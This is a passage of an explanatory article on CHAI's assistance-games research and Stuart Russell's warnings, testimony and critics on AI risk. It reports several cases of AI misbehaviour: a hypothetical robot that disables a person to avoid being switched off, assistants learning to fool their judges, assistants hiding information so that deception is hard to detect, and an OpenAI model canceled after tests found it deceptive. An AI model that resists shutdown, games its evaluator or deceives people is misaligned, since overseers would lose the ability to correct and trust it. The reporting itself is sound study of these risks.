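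This is good evidence that the assistant helps real people in this game, but 16 participants are too few to measure precisely how much. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the researchers didn't test RLHF. They argued that RLHF doesn't suit the game, since more than half of an assistant's actions are movements and a rater can't easily judge whether a step left is better than a step up. That argument is reasonable, but the imitation-trained assistant they used instead had gone through only the first stage of the usual process.

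The goals were also unusually clear. Participants could see the plan as a transparent blueprint, and the game could check every block against it. No such blueprint exists for a good essay or a fair tax system. The study measured helpfulness, which is only part of what CHAI wants from assistance games. The game had no off switch, so the study didn't test whether a capable assistant would let people stop it.

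### Attempts with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models similarly. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and another would read the finished conversation and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because only the final result would count. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, since the judge would also know the task. For a coding assistant, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

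The judge is a weak point in this plan, because an assistant might learn to fool it instead. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, guarded against this by using different judges in training and in their automated tests. Their experiment is the closest to the proposal so far, though they didn't present it as an assistance game. Serina Chang, a CHAI investigator, is a coauthor, and the center provided some of the computing.

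Suh and colleagues trained small language models as assistants in conversations with simulated users, whose aims the assistants couldn't see. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks. When the simulated user was a language model instructed to play the part, training had no measurable benefit: people preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. Using larger role-playing models did not significantly improve results in automated tests. Laidlaw and colleagues had suggested instructing a model to play the user, "possibly" with further training on real chats. These results suggest that the further training is essential, and they fit the Minecraft finding that an unrealistic simulated person produces a poor assistant.

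Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT is trying another approach. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) instruct existing language models, without new training, to keep a list of the user's possible goals in plain English. Earlier assistance games fixed the goal at the start, but this list can change during a conversation. For example, a user might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy".

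In tests on shopping, household robots and coding, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants without such a list, though language models played the users and did most of the judging. In a smaller test of 30 multiple-choice questions, the best method chose the right goal every time if it was on the list, while simpler methods managed 56% to 63%. But when a language model had to write the list, its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the alternatives. This serious limit is a small practical case of MIRI's worry about starting beliefs that leave out the right goal.

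Dragan has also worked on an approach that doesn't require the assistant to guess the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish a task themselves when they should leave important decisions to the person. They instead trained an assistant to increase the person's ability to make whatever changes she wants. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

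### One-step games and hidden information

In July 2026, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, a former CHAI student now at Princeton, published *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They proved that in certain assistance games a person can reveal her goal with a single action, and that a short calculation then gives the best strategy for the whole game. The robot works out what she would do if she ignored it, how a simple robot would respond, and which action she would therefore choose to make her goal clear.

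Their example has the same structure as the choice between toast and a sandwich. A person wants one of two block shapes, A or B. Placing a block at the side is the only good next step for A, but one of two good next steps for B. Suppose the robot initially assigns B a probability of 70%. If it assumes that the person ignores the robot, seeing her place a block at the side raises the probability it assigns to A from 30% to only 46%, so it still builds B, and nothing she can do will stop it. If it assumes that she chooses informative actions, it builds the right shape.

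This makes a robot with mistaken beliefs much easier to correct, as long as the right goal is among those it considers. But one action can't distinguish more goals than there are actions to choose from. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, so one action is far from enough to identify the right plan.

In a paper presented at a major machine learning conference in 2025, Emmons and colleagues, including Russell, studied games in which a person and an assistant each see only part of the world. They proved that even the best possible assistant must sometimes limit what the person sees. An assistant that can't speak might, for instance, blank a screen to warn of a fault that only it has noticed. It might also hide information because the person makes more mistakes when she has too much to consider, or to find out what she prefers, though it doesn't need to do the latter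 if she can tell it her preferences. Because a helpful assistant may have these reasons to hide information, deception is harder to detect. Someone who sees an assistant hide something can't conclude from that alone that its goals are wrong.

Hidden information also weakens the off-switch result, which assumes that the person knows what the machine's action is worth to her. If the machine has a test result that she doesn't, she may stop something that would have helped her, and the machine may do better by acting without asking.

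### Recommenders, Go and asking for help

The center has always worked on subjects besides assistance games. Jonathan Stray, who has degrees in computer science and journalism, joined in 2021 to work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Russell reported in 2022 that Stray's work included designs meant to reduce political polarization. Micah Carroll, a PhD student, studied how a recommender might change its users' preferences, perhaps making them easier to satisfy. With Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, he developed a way to estimate such changes and penalize a system for causing them. Carroll's work also raises a problem for assistance games, which usually treat a person's preferences as fixed. If a machine can change what people want, its designers have to decide whether it should serve people's old preferences or their new ones.

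Adam Gleave, another PhD student, worked on attacks against game-playing programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), which he wrote with Tony Wang, Russell and others, describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Russell called this "a silly strategy that no human would fall for" and took it as evidence that such programs don't understand Go in the ordinary sense. Like KataGo, AssistanceZero combines a neural network with search, and it could have similar blind spots when people behave in ways that its simulated person never did.

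One remedy is for a machine to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Khanh Nguyen, a CHAI postdoc, studied this with Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh. They began with machines that had learned the wrong goal because it happened to match the right one during training. CHAI reported that asking for help mostly solves this problem, although current methods have "substantial weaknesses". The team then built a set of test environments, introduced in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), in which a machine must decide when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. The off-switch theory explains why an uncertain machine should defer, and this research tests whether machines can recognize when they need to.

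Russell's preferred remedy, provable safety, is more ambitious, because nobody knows how large neural networks work inside. In October 2022, the center held a workshop in Berkeley to plan research on provably safe systems. Participants included AI researchers, specialists in safety engineering, control theory and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software does what it should), and people from philosophy, health care and defense.

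This broader aim now seems to matter more to the center than assistance games do. In 2022 Russell described the assistance game as one formal version of the center's new model for AI. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited posters on 15 topics. Assistance games shared a topic with human-AI collaboration, while formal verification, program synthesis and probabilistic programming each had their own. A call for posters is only a rough guide to a center's priorities, but the center also describes its mission as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles", without mentioning assistance games. Assistance games are probably now one of several active lines of research, and former students at MIT and Princeton are doing much of the newest work on them.

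## Stuart Russell's public warnings, from autonomous weapons to the OpenAI trial

Russell has taken his concerns about AI to a far larger audience than the center's papers reach. He warns about machines that pursue the wrong goal and machines that do exactly what a malicious owner wants. He proposes assistance games to address the first danger, but they would do little about the second, where he has asked for laws from the beginning.

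### Autonomous weapons and the Reith Lectures

In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognize people's faces and kill them. Russell's main concern was that one person could launch a million autonomous drones, whereas every rifle needs someone to aim and fire it. This would make the drones cheap weapons of mass destruction. He asked for a treaty to ban them. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that requested a report on autonomous weapons from the Secretary-General but did not ban them.

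In December 2021, Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series by a prominent thinker. One of the four lectures was about weapons, another was about jobs, and the last set out his proposal for machines that are unsure what people want. A reviewer in Prospect (*How dangerous is AI?*, 2021) thought the lectures made listeners face how little anyone can know about a hyper-intelligent machine. Few politicians talked about losing control of AI until ChatGPT appeared a year later.

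### The pause letter and the Senate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed the letter, according to Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

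That May, Russell told CNN (2023) that he was worried about language models because nobody understands how they work, so nobody knows whether they reason or have "their own internal goals that they've learned". He had proposed a very different kind of machine, whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences.

On July 25, 2023, he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His proposals were more specific than the letter's:

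- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being, least of all one connected to nuclear weapons.
- Systems should have a kill switch, which someone must use if they break into other computers or copy themselves.
- Companies should have to withdraw a system from the market if it breaks the rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons.

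These rules govern what a system does, so a regulator could enforce them without knowing how the system works inside. Russell calls such limits "red lines". A company couldn't put a model on the market until it could guarantee that the model would stay within them. In September 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that this approach "puts the existential risk on the company". He said that China already had rules for generative AI, while the United States and Britain had no red lines.

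That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for an independent body to license advanced models, but it never became law.

### What the European Union adopted

Russell's first Senate proposal became law in Europe. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design any system that talks to people to make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. Many others had asked for the same rule, and it is hard to know how much difference Russell made.

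CHAI has made a larger claim for Russell on another part of the Act, crediting him with being "instrumental" in getting the EU to class recommender systems as high-risk, a category that brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The claim fits an earlier draft, from June 2023, when the European Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list. But negotiators dropped that item, and the final list doesn't include recommender systems as a category. A recommender system could still qualify under another heading, such as systems intended to influence how people vote. The EU regulates the large platforms' recommenders mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires those platforms to assess the risks and to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling.

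Russell may have helped change the Parliament's position, but the change didn't survive. The center's statement is wrong as a description of the law.

### The association and the "arms race"

Russell is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Nitzberg has been interim executive director. The association brings together researchers on long-term risks and researchers on present harms, two groups that often meet separately. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit, and a second there a year later. So far it has mostly held meetings and made public appeals, and no government has credited it with bringing about a law.

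In October 2025, Russell signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and strong public support for building it.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the danger but are stuck in an "arms race", and he asked governments to restrain it, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared the race to Russian roulette and said that no chief executive could disarm "unilaterally". He told NDTV that several of them privately wished they could stop. One had said that the best realistic outcome was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because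 it would make governments regulate.

These conversations were private, and Russell named only Amodei, whom he described as the only executive to say so publicly. The argument doesn't really depend on the conversations. If each company fears that its rivals will carry on, it has a reason to carry on too, even if all of them would prefer to stop. A rule that applies to every company removes that reason.

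### The OpenAI trial

Russell made the same argument under oath on May 4, 2026, at the OpenAI trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk accused Altman of breaking promises to keep it one. Musk wanted damages and Altman's removal from the board. Altman replied that Musk was trying to hobble a competitor.

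Musk's lawyers tried to show the jury why those promises mattered. They cited old emails in which the founders discussed the need for a public-spirited counterweight to Google DeepMind, and called Russell, the only expert witness to speak directly about AI technology, according to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026), a copy of a TechCrunch report.

Russell's main point was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people at many tasks. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," he told the court, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He expected the winner's lead to keep growing. Coming second would therefore be a serious disadvantage, so a company may feel it can't spare the time for safety testing. Russell called this "winner take all" struggle a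 threat to humanity in its own right and described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

The growing lead is the step most open to doubt. Several companies have had the best model since 2022, and so far the others have caught up. Russell could answer that none of those models was AGI, and that a system able to do AI research on its own might improve itself faster than rivals could follow. But if the companies believe a lead would grow, the race is dangerous even if they are wrong.

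Early in the trial, before the jurors came in, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers, and Musk's in particular, to keep to the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose as a charity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She only partly succeeded in keeping the wider debate out, since Musk had already told the jury about his "extreme concerns", and Russell was able to list the risks of racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users spiraling into psychosis.

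The testimony was limited as evidence against OpenAI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that it gave jurors a way to think about the race but did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a particular founding commitment. Russell was there to explain AI, not to assess the corporate documents that contained those commitments. His argument also doesn't depend on whether a lab is a nonprofit, because a charity that believed the race was winner-take-all would feel much of the same pressure to hurry.

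It applies equally to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk, despite the risks he described, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". A victory for Musk could have slowed OpenAI by threatening its plans to go public, but xAI would have been free to continue. The court could not order Russell's usual remedy, a rule that binds every company.

Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour, which gives an opponent an obvious reason to question his independence. The fee probably didn't change what he said, because the 2023 pause letter, which he signed before Musk sued, already described the labs as caught in an out-of-control race. The fee is a better reason for caution about his choice to appear for one competitor against another, because the payment made a general warning look like support for Musk. The jury had to decide whose account of OpenAI's founding to believe,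 so no verdict could show whether Russell was right about the race.

### Certification instead of slowing down

By September 2026 the companies themselves were discussing restraint. Amodei had published a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that compared the situation to a Formula 1 race in which a safety car slows everyone down without stopping them. He proposed placing independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, setting common standards for leading companies in democratic countries, and then trying to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him.

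Russell rejected the comparison in the Guardian, as InternetUA reported. He argued that slowing down buys time, but nobody knows how much time safety research needs. He preferred the rule for aircraft, under which a new plane enters service only after it has passed every test and a government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened the alternative to Boeing releasing a new plane every year and hoping it had finished the tests. He still found some common ground with Amodei on a closer reading of the letter.

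Later that month OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information. In the same interview, according to InternetUA, he again called for compulsory government certification and said it was a mistake to treat alignment as something a company does once before leaving the system to run by itself. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can stop a release because of its own tests, but under Russell's rule it would not have had the choice.

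Aviation is a more complicated example than Russell sometimes suggests. In a Q&A for the association, summarized by Stellar Moments, he said that Boeing had bypassed certification to rush out the 737 Max 8. Two crashes killed 346 people, and he put the total cost at about $80 billion. But the US aviation regulator did certify the plane, after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. The case supports strict, independent certification, but it also shows the danger of a regulator depending on a company for expertise. AI regulators would be at least as dependent, because most of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that make them. In the same session, Russell also called for strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm whether or not they had been careless. Companies would then need insurance, and insurers would demand better safety procedures.

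Certification also works badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models might be as dangerous as giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). Users could strip out the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. His 2023 proposal for recalls would fail here because a company can't recall a model that people have already copied. He suggested building chips with a security lock that nobody could remove. This might work for new chips if nearly every manufacturer took part, but it wouldn't affect chips that people already own.

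### Whether his view has changed

Russell still supports the technical solution he offered in *Human Compatible* (2019), though a reader of the October 2026 headline might think he had given up on it. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), the book started from the claim that nobody can fully specify what people want. Assistance games were his answer to that problem. In the November 2026 interview, he still proposed machines that remain uncertain about their goals. He added that when such a machine lacks information, it should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's.

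Russell has also long resisted the idea that alignment means settling every moral question. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he wrote that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma". He thought it "far from impossible" to handle people's conflicting values, for instance with a machine that adds up everyone's benefits.

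His view of regulation has changed more. In 2019 he wrote that a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no effect, since the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method of meeting such a requirement. He hoped that researchers would develop the method first and that governments would then require it. There is still no such method for large language models, yet he now wants governments to demand proof of safety. The red lines partly answer his old objection, because "do not copy yourself" is much clearer than "be safe". He deals with the rest by putting the burden of proof on companies, which could not sell a model unless they showed it was safe. He probably changed his position because companies built powerful systems on the old foundation before his alternative was ready.

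### The critics

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, responded to Russell's *Human Compatible* in the New York Times in 2019. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that, told to reduce carbon dioxide, decides to get rid of the people who produce it. Mitchell argued that a machine clever enough to do this would have the common sense to know that nobody wanted it. She and Russell also debated the risk on the Munk Debates podcast. Russell replies that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too, since a confidence trickster can understand his victims well. Recent evidence favors Russell on this point. The model that OpenAI canceled was advanced enough to be the company's next release, and tests still found it deceptive. Mitchell also complains more broadly that people talk about superintelligence without understanding what intelligence is.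 That is harder to answer, though it counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, took Mitchell's side at a Munk Debate in 2023, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. In an online exchange with Russell in 2019, he argued that people want power and survival because of evolution, and that machines would have no such instincts unless someone built them in. Russell answered with his example of the robot that fetches coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it disables her first. It therefore disables her if it can, even though it has no survival instinct.

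LeCun thought that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard against this. Russell replied that designers leave out important things all the time, and gave social media as an example. The arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about whether designers can foresee enough of what might go wrong. LeCun has also called today's language models overrated and a technological dead end, as The Decoder reported in an article on the 2025 superintelligence statement. The models have become much more capable since then, so his criticism is now a weaker reason for calm. Russell has warned that inflated expectations could end in a crash like that of the dot-com companies.

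Russell has been less persuasive when he guesses at his critics' motives. A 2016 report from a Stanford study of AI had said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell fairly objected that the report gave no argument or evidence for this claim. He then attributed the claim to "tribalism", which has no bearing on whether it is true.

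Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an earlier paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the pause letter ignored exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Fortune (2023) reported in July that another group of experts rejected the extinction scenario and wanted Britain to lead on professional and technical standards for people who work in AI. Russell treats the two kinds of harm as parts of one problem. Most of the dangers he listed in court are already happening, and three of his four Senate proposals would apply to systems that exist today. But the headlines are nearly always about extinction, and his choice of phrases such as "Russian roulette" makes this likely.

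A newer version of the criticism is aimed at the companies. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that pays for it should demand more than promises of economic growth. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. That history is doubtful, since Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and Russell was making his case before most of today's AI companies existed or had anything to sell. Ball's point has more force against one part of Russell's evidence, what chief executives tell him in private, because they gain from making their products sound powerful.
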